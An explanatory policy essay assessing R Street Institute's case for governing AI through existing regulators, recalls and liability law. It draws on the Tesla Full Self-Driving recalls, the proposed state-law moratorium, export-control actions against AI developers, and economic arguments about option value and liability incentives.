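# R Street Institute's case for governing AI through existing regulators and liability law

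## What does R Street propose, and why does it prefer remedies after harm?

The R Street Institute is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that promotes free markets and limited government. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there, is the main author of its case on artificial intelligence. He argues that the United States already governs AI through agencies, statutes and courts that are older than the technology, and that lawmakers should use these before adding anything new. He makes this case most fully in the policy study *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (April 2023).

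Much of the dispute is about when the law should act. *Ex ante regulation* means rules that a developer must meet before building or selling a product, such as a licence, a compulsory audit or an agency's approval. *Ex post remedies*, such as lawsuits, fines and recalls, come after harm or deception has occurred. Ex ante regulation goes with the *precautionary principle*, under which the law restricts a technology until its developers show that it is safe. Ex post remedies go with *permissionless innovation*, Thierer's term for letting anyone develop and release a technology and using the law to deal with problems as they appear. Thierer's companion study, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), likens the precautionary principle to treating inventions as guilty until proven innocent.

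The other half of his programme is *soft law*, meaning non-binding standards, codes and guidance that shape conduct. One example is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023 for companies to use voluntarily.

### The argument of the 2023 study

Thierer starts by arguing that technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies do, which scholars call the pacing problem. A formal rule takes months and often years to write, so a rule aimed at one product may arrive after its successor is on sale. AI makes this worse because almost every sector of the economy uses it and nobody agrees on what counts as AI. Developers can also move to countries that treat them better. Congress is too divided to pass much, so soft law will have to fill the gap whether or not anyone prefers it.

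Winter and Bullock (2026), who disagree with Thierer about a great deal, give a good illustration in *Radical Optionality*. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models that would have covered only those costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new bill. But Winter and Bullock blame the drafting, since an agency with power to update the definition could have kept up. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against fixing numbers in a statute than against ex ante rules in general.

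Thierer thinks regulators cannot predict where a technology is heading, which makes speed matter more. His evidence is mostly historical. In 1959 an economist proposed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the airwaves, auction radio spectrum. People in the room laughed, and the agency kept handing out licences until the 1990s, which by Thierer's account delayed investment in wireless services for decades. The internet fared better under a framework the Clinton administration adopted in 1997, which called for government to hold back and let the private sector lead. These cases lead Thierer to prefer small steps that are easy to reverse. They are fair evidence about what happens when an agency decides who may enter a market, but rules meant to prevent injury are a different case. The argument also assumes that courts or recalls will still be able to remedy most harms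 from AI.

Approval would take time even if regulators had perfect foresight. Thierer cites the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) as a warning, because some scholars had proposed it as a model for assessing AI. The law requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions. Early statements sometimes ran to fewer than ten pages, but the average now exceeds 600 pages and takes four and a half years, and some have taken 17 years or longer. Each stage of such a process is a "veto point" where opponents can stop a project, and the law has delayed clean-energy projects as well as others. Developers update some AI systems weekly or even daily, so an audit that took nearly as long would describe an outdated version.

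The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does harm because projects have to wait for their environmental impact statements. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, one of the bills Thierer was discussing, would have made companies assess their systems, file the results with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and try to reduce any harm they found. His description of the bill doesn't mention companies having to wait for permission. He does make his prediction of delays conditional on the government enforcing audits through a rigid regime. The NEPA analogy is therefore a strong argument against licensing and pre-market approval, but a much weaker one against a duty to file a report.

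Thierer also objects that officials could use compulsory audits for political ends. An auditor of accounts can check whether the figures add up, but there is no comparable test for how much privacy or safety an algorithm should provide, so whoever holds office can decide. He again cites the FCC, whose officials used to send broadcasters letters of inquiry about their programmes. The letters implied that a station's licence was at risk, and the agency got its way without a court fight over free speech. Both parties already accuse technology companies of rigging algorithms against them, so he expects both to use an audit law the same way.

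Winter and Bullock describe a 2026 dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic that gives this worry some support. The government appeared to them to be punishing the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. But the powers involved were old ones, meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Officials can evidently use existing law to pressure an AI company, even if no new rules are passed.

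When soft law fails, Thierer falls back on existing law. This includes consumer-protection statutes, civil-rights statutes, recall authority (an agency's power to have a defective product repaired or withdrawn after sale) and the common law, which judges develop case by case and which is mainly state law in the United States. He observes that the country never had a Federal Computer Commission, but computer makers have always been subject to these laws.

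In the study, Thierer accepts that some ex ante constraints "may eventually become more necessary and perhaps workable", and that Congress could "tweak" old laws if new or persistent problems appear. He does not object to voluntary audits, and he thinks government's own use of algorithms deserves closer oversight than private use, because governments can coerce people. He also proposes that NIST and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, form a standing committee where companies, researchers and activists would work out best practices. Two months later, in R Street Institute's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, he repeated that further steps might be needed to fill gaps. He gives no test for when they are needed, and "novel or persistent problems" is vague enough that one reader could think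 the condition is already met and another that it never will be.

### What Congress would do

In testimony to a House subcommittee in 2024, Thierer said Congress should not create an AI agency or require a licence to build a model. Existing agencies should oversee AI sector by sector (he counted 436 federal departments), and lawmakers should begin with an inventory of what those agencies can already do. He argued that separate bills on privacy or driverless cars might pass where one enormous AI bill would fail. Any rules should apply to what a system does in use, not to the data and code that go into it.

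The programme also includes federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2024 Thierer conceded that Congress could not preempt everything the states do about AI, and he expected preemption to be easier for drones or driverless cars than for insurance, policing or schools.

By April 2025 Thierer was more urgent. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a filing to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Thierer (2025) reported that state and local legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, against 743 in all of 2024. (A count of bills is a poor measure of what companies have to comply with, since bills are not laws.) His first choice was for Congress to preempt state rules that obstruct commerce and speech across state lines. Since Congress might not agree on what should replace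 those rules, he proposed a learning-period moratorium as a fallback. It would temporarily bar new AI-specific regulation, chiefly by the states, though his version would also bind federal agencies. This would give small companies room to grow and policymakers time to find out which problems are real.

He cites two precedents. A 1998 act stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, and a 2004 act kept federal regulators from burdening the young commercial human spaceflight industry. Both are much narrower than a bar on regulating a technology that he himself says affects every sector.

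Much of R Street's backstop is state law, so it matters which state laws would survive the moratorium. The filing is clear that laws predating the moratorium would still apply to AI, and Thierer names unfair and deceptive practices law, civil-rights law, recall authority, common-law remedies and sector-specific rules. A state attorney general could therefore still sue the maker of a deceptive chatbot under an ordinary consumer-protection statute, and an injured person could still sue in tort, the branch of law that covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

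At a minimum, the moratorium would stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of the most advanced ("frontier") models, as SB 1047 would have done. Thierer also wanted Congress to consider blocking laws like Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. He objects to the paperwork such laws require in advance and to terms like "consequential decisions", which states' bills define differently.

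The difficult cases lie between these groups. One is a state amending an old statute so that it plainly covers AI, which Thierer has recommended. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, quotes Thierer's advice that Virginia should drop a broad AI bill and adapt existing law instead. One of the narrower measures Thierer preferred would have required a disclosure on AI-generated content, but on a plain reading, a moratorium on new AI-specific rules would forbid that too. According to R Street's later commentary, *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, general privacy and cybersecurity rules would survive, while new rules on automated decisions would count as "backdoor AI regulation". This distinction leaves some doubt about whether states could amend existing laws to fill gaps, which is R Street's own preferred remedy.

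Congress came close to trying the idea in 2025. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that a clause in the budget bill H.R. 1 would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targets AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The clause restricted states more than Thierer's filing did, because it covered laws they had already passed, and it did not restrict federal agencies. According to LawAI, a legal research group, later versions cut the term to five years, exempted "generally applicable" laws, and made the ban depend on whether a state took certain federal broadband money. The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

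Critics objected most to the clause's lack of replacement oversight. Hung (2026) calls it "barren of substitute oversight", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal rule in its place. R Street can answer that existing law is the substitute, but the Carnegie finding suggests that such a clause may be hard to pass. Major preemption laws have usually been bipartisan bargains between people who want regulation and an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule.

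In June 2026 the press reported that the White House might offer technology companies some preemption of state AI law if they backed a package of online-safety bills. R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), by Josh Withrow and Thierer, urged companies and Congress to refuse. The Kids Online Safety Act would let the FTC decide which speech harms minors, they argued, and the App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify the age of every mobile user. The third bill, the NO FAKES Act, concerns digital imitations of real people. In return, Withrow and Thierer expected only "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would leave existing state rules in place and add federal mandates. Their position is broadly consistent with the 2023 study, since giving the FTC power over harmful speech would repeat the earlier problem with the FCC.

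In September 2026 Thierer and a colleague criticised a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and set prison terms of up to 20 years. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) weighs the bill against a projected $10.3 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. It also points out that a pause would shrink AI companies' returns, which Sanders had earlier proposed to use to fund public programmes. Thierer and his colleague take the bill seriously, writing that pundits and policymakers now discuss such ideas openly.

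The midterm elections in November 2026 gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer expects investigations and subpoenas, no comprehensive federal AI law, and more state rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots. Londono (2026) is more optimistic in the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reasoning that any bill must survive the veto of a president who favours light regulation, which leaves room for a modest one. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted oversight of frontier models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records, although this was the field Thierer most wanted to keep free of state law. Their laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and are milder than SB 1047.

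### Is waiting the same as keeping one's options open?

The best theoretical case for R Street's patience comes from finance. A *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. When the future is uncertain and the investment is hard to undo, that right has value, and investing today gives it up. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another free-market think tank, applies this to legislation and argues that the benefits of adopting a rule now must outweigh both its immediate costs and the lost flexibility.

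To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a rule costs 10 and cannot be repealed. It prevents harm worth 30 if a danger is real, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it is. Adopting the rule now has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2. Waiting for the facts and adopting it only if the danger proves real has an expected value of 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8. Adopting the rule now is better than never adopting it, but waiting is better still.

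But waiting is worth 8 only if the government can act once it knows. If it has only a one-in-four chance of managing to act, waiting is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2, no better than acting now, and any harm done in the meantime lowers that value further. The disagreement over option value is largely about this probability.

Rinehart thinks the government already has the means to act on AI. He counts more than 500 federal documents that bear on it, along with an open FTC investigation, product-recall powers and several discrimination cases, and he praises the Massachusetts attorney general for simply announcing that existing consumer law covers AI. Winter and Bullock, who name Thierer as the voice of the "permissionless" view, start from the same pacing problem and the same distrust of prediction, and they also oppose heavy regulation now. But they disagree that a government can wait without preparing.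 They assume that AI might transform the economy within ten years, that nobody knows how, that a technology with military uses will eventually need some oversight, and that the capacity to provide it takes years to build. If these assumptions are right, a government that only waits will lack that capacity when it needs it.

Winter and Bullock would start now by requiring frontier developers to report to a federal office on their models and security, and by giving legal protection to employees who warn the government of serious dangers. They would also have Congress establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, in law and fund it properly. They think the burden is tiny, since about five companies would each have sent one email every few months under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed.

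Thierer's history of NEPA is the best reply to this argument, better than anything in Rinehart. Environmental impact statements also began at under ten pages. Winter and Bullock concede that reporting duties could become onerous but trust good drafting and oversight by elected officials to prevent it, and NEPA's drafters could have said roughly the same. Winter and Bullock's argument also depends heavily on their first assumption, which they leave others to defend. A reader who thinks transformative AI is remote has little reason to spend what they call an "almost unlimited" amount preparing for it.

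On the moratorium, however, the option argument clearly counts against R Street. States that choose to wait can still legislate later, but a five- or ten-year bar would take away that power. Congress could lift the bar, but it passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and Winter and Bullock conclude that a broad preemption act would probably be neither reversed nor followed by federal rules. Thierer can hardly dispute that Congress is unlikely to act, since in 2023 he gave congressional paralysis as one of his reasons for relying on soft law, and in November 2026 he forecast more of it. Rinehart's essay is a good argument for restraint in Texas and Virginia, the two states whose bills he criticises, but it does not support a law that takes the choice away from them.

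Otherwise, the two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Thierer acknowledged in 2024 that existing agencies might need more resources or training, and the standing committee he wants would draw on NIST, which also houses the testing centre that Winter and Bullock want to expand. They disagree about whether to use compulsion and whether government should learn of a danger before anyone is hurt. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They write that releasing a model like that to the public without warning would probably not have broken any law.

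## Which agencies and statutes already cover AI, and how far do they reach?

Thierer's usual reply to people who call AI a "Wild West" is a list. Writing in 2023 on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, he pointed out that the federal government has 2.1 million employees and that agencies from the FTC to the Securities and Exchange Commission were already turning to AI. The April 2023 study by Thierer has a fuller inventory, which also takes in insurance and the common law. These are its main federal entries:

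| Power | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| FTC: unfair or deceptive practices | A business misleads consumers about something that matters to them, or is likely to cause them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh | An order to stop; usually no fine for a first offence |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA): recalls | A vehicle has a safety defect or breaks a federal safety standard | Free repair, replacement or a refund |
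| Food and Drug Administration (FDA): recalls | A medical device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death | An order to stop distribution and recall the device |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC): recalls | A defect in a consumer product creates a substantial risk of injury | Repair, replacement or a refund |
| Civil-rights statutes on employment | An employer discriminates by race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait | Back pay, damages, changes to hiring |
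| Credit and housing statutes | A lender or landlord discriminates, or a lender refuses credit without giving reasons | Damages, penalties, court orders |
| Privacy statutes | A health provider, a financial firm or a children's online service mishandles personal data | Penalties, orders to change practices |

These laws apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, a lender that rejects an applicant must give reasons whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision.

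The FTC's 2025 case against Workado is a typical use of its power. Workado advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy, and the FTC alleged that the figure for general writing was 53 per cent. In August the agency finalised an order that bars Workado from making such claims without evidence. But a company that describes a powerful model honestly to its customers has not deceived them, so the FTC would have to prove a likely injury to consumers. That is easier with a children's app that leaks data than with a model that helps strangers hack into a power company.

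The civil-rights statutes have a different weakness, because much of the federal enforcement against biased algorithms now depends on who is president. Complaints about these algorithms usually concern *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The statutes remain in force, and private plaintiffs can still use them.

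Recalls work very well for AI that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can update the system without asking customers to do anything. Other recalls depend on customers' cooperation, and Thierer cites a 2022 poll for the CPSC in which 80 per cent of consumers said they do everything a recall notice asks. A recall is useless once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can make them give back their copies.

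### The driverless-car case

Thierer uses the driverless car as his model for the rest of AI. In September 2016 NHTSA said it was considering pre-market approval for highly automated vehicles, which would have banned their manufacture and sale until the agency had assessed their safety. It cited Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) aircraft certification as a possible template. NHTSA admitted that pre-market approval would need a new statute and far more resources, and that FAA certification typically takes three to five years. Certifying the Boeing 787 took eight years and 200,000 hours of FAA staff time.

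Those hours amount to only about a dozen people working full time. The eight years matter more. Thierer argues that because human drivers kill so many people, a long delay to a safer alternative would itself cause deaths. His argument is good if the delayed cars are safer, but a safety assessment is one way to find out whether they are.

The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, quietly dropped the idea. In 2017 and 2018 it published versions "2.0" and "3.0" of its guidance, which replaced "shall" and "must" with "should consider". In 2019 it set up a council that continued to consult companies about new kinds of transport. The Biden administration mostly kept this approach, and Thierer concluded that soft law, backed by recalls, could be a model for other kinds of AI.

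Thierer's evidence that the backstop works is the February 2023 recall of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, software for steering, braking and accelerating on city streets. He wrote in both the study and the blog post that NHTSA "mandated" the recall.

Tesla gave a different account in the chronology it submitted as part of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). According to Tesla, the agency raised its concerns on 25 January and asked the company to file a recall notice. After several meetings, Tesla decided on 7 February to carry out what it called a voluntary recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall covered 362,758 vehicles, and the remedy was a free over-the-air update. NHTSA never had to issue an order, though its power to seek one presumably helped. The episode is good evidence that an agency can get a quick fix from a cooperative company,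 but little evidence of what happens when a company refuses.

Tesla classed FSD Beta as Level 2, meaning the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible. The 2016 proposal concerned highly automated vehicles, so it would not have covered the software in Thierer's main example.

### What NHTSA has found since

The 2023 recall covered four faults: driving through some intersections on a late yellow light, pausing too briefly at stop signs, responding poorly to changes in the speed limit, and going straight from turn-only lanes. Tesla knew of no injuries or deaths from them.

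In April 2024 NHTSA published its findings on Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, 75 of which the agency placed in a separate category for FSD Beta. One of those 75 was fatal. The investigation had already led to another recall, in December 2023, which Tesla again filed itself after discussions with the agency.

NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a correction. Some reports also described cars going straight from turn-only lanes, a fault the 2023 update was supposed to fix. Tesla has changed the software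 many times since that update, so a later version may have brought back a problem the update had fixed. Either way, a recall corrects the version on the road at the time, and the agency has to keep monitoring later ones.

A third inquiry concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. In November 2023 a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA in June 2024, and the agency opened an investigation that October. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem by March 2026, and in those it had reviewed, the software gave no warning of poor visibility until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

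NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, explains that the agency must complete this stage before it can pursue a recall. The case reached this stage, the last before a possible recall, more than two years after the pedestrian's death. Investigations after harm can evidently be slow too. Developers and their future customers bear the delay when a product needs approval, but during a recall investigation the product stays on the road and other people bear the risk.

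None of this proves that FSD is more dangerous than an unaided driver. NHTSA does not know the true crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives automatic data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of police-reported crashes. Senator Markey's office (2026) has complained to the agency of "dangerous gaps" in its data on automated driving.

Much of what NHTSA knows comes from its Standing General Order, which requires carmakers to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a driver-assistance system being in use. The visibility investigation began with such reports. Winter and Bullock want similar compulsory reporting for frontier models. The example Thierer holds up would work far worse without NHTSA's reporting requirement, though he can fairly reply that NHTSA imposed it under a statute it already had. But for most other uses of AI, no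 agency collects anything comparable.

The public sees only part of these reports. In July 2025 a Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man, Stephen Field. Local news coverage did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a redacted report in which Tesla told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged. The published version does not show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD.

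Tesla has since deployed truly driverless cars, still without pre-market approval. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had itself certified that they met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day and will examine how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Thierer recommends this order, in which a company deploys its product without prior approval and regulators review it afterward.

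### Medicine and aviation

Some of the regimes on Thierer's list require approval before a product can be sold or used. The FDA has recall authority, but it also reviews many medical devices before they can be sold, and in his blog post Thierer counts its approval of AI devices as part of existing oversight. He and others have attacked proposals for an "FDA for algorithms", although the FDA already plays that role for medical algorithms. Aircraft also need certification in advance, and in the same post Thierer suggests that the FAA is overregulating autonomous systems.

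This is consistent if his point is only that AI is already governed to some extent. It is a problem if he uses the inventory to show that remedies after harm are enough, because the government has never relied on them alone in medicine or aviation.

The FDA's experience also bears on Thierer's claim that advance review cannot keep up with software. The agency has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices. Under guidance it reissued in August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application, setting out the updates it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without applying again. This answers much of Thierer's objection for a program that reads X-rays, because its maker can describe likely improvements in advance. It would help less with a general-purpose model,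 because developers often discover what such a model can do only after training it.

### What limits the agencies

In *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, law professors Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) are more cautious about the same agencies. They note that an agency can demand documents a company would otherwise keep secret, and can act on a risk spread across many people when no single victim could sue. But Congress underfunds many agencies, AI companies pay much better than the government, and priorities change with each administration. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. For "major questions" of policy, judges increasingly expect Congress to have granted the power explicitly.

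A later FTC case illustrates the political problem. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a tool that could produce fake customer reviews, and barred the company from selling any such service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint did not establish a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Congress had not changed the statute in the meantime. Even if the second decision was right, it is doubtful that a developer or consumer could have predicted both.

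R Street does not want agencies to solve the problem by stretching old statutes, which puts Thierer in an awkward position. In June 2023, he and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, wrote *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal network. Under a heading about a coming "avalanche" of AI regulation, they listed the FTC's blog posts on AI and new guidance on hiring software from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job-discrimination law. In his 2023 Technology Liberation Front post, Thierer cited the FTC's posts and a memo from the same commission as reassuring evidence of "real-time algorithmic governance in action".

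He does not say in either piece where applying a statute ends and stretching it begins, though there may be a principled line. This makes the inventory hard to rely on, because agencies that read their powers narrowly will leave gaps that a divided Congress may not fill, and R Street is likely to object to a broad reading.

### An export control used as a licence

No agency on Thierer's list reviews general-purpose models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's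 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the United States. The law has long covered weapons and goods with military uses. A company that offers a model online to customers in many countries would struggle to exclude every foreign user overnight, which is probably why an export control could lead it to withdraw the model.

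The episode supports Thierer's warnings about official discretion, but officials needed no new licensing statute to act, as in the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the public comment and court review required for ordinary regulations. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not disclose how its framework works. Developers therefore face something like a licensing requirement, with no published standard for meeting it. A licensing law could be slow and burdensome in all the ways Thierer describes, but it would at least have to specify what a company must do to pass.

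### Would a new AI agency do better?

In their Federalist Society post, Chilson and Thierer made two main objections to a dedicated AI regulator. They argued that Congress creates agencies to concentrate expertise, but the knowledge needed to judge AI in transport has little in common with the knowledge needed for music or policing, and dozens of existing agencies already have the relevant expertise. They also argued that a body with authority over every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy.

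Chilson and Thierer also feared *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Established firms can gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs, and the two thought a new agency would probably favour the leading companies over open-source developers. They were writing shortly after a Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had welcomed regulation.

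The argument about expertise is strong against a regulator for all uses of AI, but Chilson and Thierer acknowledge that there is a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place might have some advantage. A small body that only tested the most advanced models would need to know little beyond that core. It would not have to understand music or policing. Transport and medical regulators, meanwhile, are not well placed to judge whether a model can find thousands of unknown software flaws. Capture is the greater danger for such a body, because Chilson and Thierer consider single-industry regulators the most vulnerable to it and there are only a few frontier developers.

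Sharma and Rozenshtein also see serious drawbacks in a single AI agency, and in 2024 they saw no prospect of one in the short or medium term. Their remaining disagreement with R Street is about how well existing agencies can cope. Chilson and Thierer advised looking for serious risks that no agency handles well, and starting by strengthening whichever agency has experience in that field. This approach would be sensible for hiring software or medical devices, but it offers no solution for a frontier model, whose most serious risks may fall outside every agency's field.

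## Can lawsuits make AI developers careful enough?

Where no agency has authority over an AI product, R Street relies on the courts. Thierer lists product liability (the liability of makers and sellers for injuries from defective products), negligence, failure to warn and contract law among the remedies that already apply. He argues that courts adapt these to new technology case by case, and that developers make their products safer to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Insurers add to this pressure, and he notes that many organisations improved their cybersecurity partly because their insurers demanded it. Thierer is confident that liability will reach AI, and worries more about whether it will "impose too great a burden", given how readily Americans sue.

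### What a plaintiff must prove

The details vary from state to state, but the four main claims look roughly like this:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What AI makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the plaintiff a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would, and so caused an injury | There is no settled idea of reasonable care in training or testing a model |
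| Design defect | The design caused the injury, and usually also that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | The plaintiff may have to show that software is a product at all, and then needs an expert to show that different training or filters would have helped |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a risk and gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Developers discover some risks only after release, and bystanders never see the warning |
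| Breach of contract | The developer made a binding promise and broke it, causing a loss | Terms of service often promise little and cap damages, and bystanders have no contract |

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. Bad advice from a chatbot resembles those ideas, but a missing age check, or a feature that keeps a lonely teenager talking, is more like a faulty part. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore focus on design. CJR's *Get Ready for More Big Tech Lawsuits About Design, Not Content* (2026) traces this strategy from social media to chatbots.

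Causation is hard to prove in lawsuits over AI. If a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, the fault could lie in the code, the training data or the way several subsystems interacted. With a chatbot, the injury usually also depends on a human decision, and the developer will argue that the user would have acted the same way anyway. Nobody can reliably recreate the accident either, since a model may answer the same question differently the next time. The developer holds most of the records, and plaintiffs generally see them only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

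### The case for leaving it to judges

The fullest scholarly defence of the common law here comes from outside R Street. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, argues that general rules on injury, fraud and contract can already handle AI, and that changes to the law should be "rare, modest, and general". Much of his evidence is historical. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required licensed elevator attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, which probably pleased the attendants' union more than it protected passengers. (Early elevator statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which are much easier to defend.)

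Dickinson admits that negligence and design-defect law are hard to apply when nobody can find the fault, and he offers courts several options. They could leave victims to bear the loss and let people insure themselves. Insured victims would be compensated, but the developer would have no reason to take more care.

Courts could also use *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets them infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only through carelessness. The best precedent is the litigation over Toyotas that accelerated by themselves. A federal judge let it proceed in 2013 even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the precise software bug, which is good evidence that a claim can survive when the software is opaque. But a car that accelerates by itself has plainly malfunctioned, whereas even a carefully built chatbot sometimes gives a bad answer, so a bad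 answer would be much weaker evidence of carelessness.

A third possibility is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was not careless. Dickinson also describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to count an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and machines that do the same task. This standard would get stricter as the technology improves, without a legislature having to amend it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have four accidents per million miles and do 90 per cent of the driving, while AI systems have one accident per million miles and do the rest. The average weighted by miles is 3.7, so a system with a rate of three passes. If AI systems later do 90 per cent of the driving, the average falls to 1.3 and the same system fails.

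Dickinson does not choose among these options, because he is arguing that courts have plenty to work with, and he is convincing about that. But a developer deciding today how much to spend on safety cannot tell which rule a court will apply in five years. Courts in different states may also choose different rules. Thierer objects to this kind of uncertainty when state legislatures cause it.

### When does the threat of a lawsuit work?

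Even if courts can assign blame after an accident, the threat of a lawsuit may not make firms careful beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard test for choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

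Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability for AI. A developer usually understands its own model better than an official does, so it can pick the cheapest effective precaution. But a government may know more than a software company about which biological information is dangerous. Liability also tends to cost less to administer, because courts spend money only on the cases people bring, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike. The other two considerations are bigger problems for R Street's case.

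Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million, so a $50 million precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a firm with $1 billion in assets can lose at most $1 billion, so it expects to pay only 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Strict liability does not help, because the firm still cannot pay more than it has. The firm would need at least $5 billion in assets for its expected loss to match the cost of the precaution.

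A developer with $50 billion in assets could pay the full $10 billion, so it would buy the precaution if it expected victims to sue and win. If victims had only a 40 per cent chance of tracing the harm to the developer and winning, its expected payment would fall to 0.4 × $100 million = $40 million, and it would not buy the precaution either. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages by 2.5 in the cases that succeed, and punitive damages sometimes have a somewhat similar effect.

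Liability can therefore give a very rich developer good incentives over a wide range of harms, provided victims can identify the developer and prove their case. Such a developer also has a reputation and future profits to protect, which the calculation leaves out. The incentive weakens when a disaster, such as a pandemic, causes more damage than the company could pay for. For a small developer, much less damage is enough to exceed that limit. A start-up that adapts a downloaded model may own almost nothing, and an anonymous developer may never be sued.

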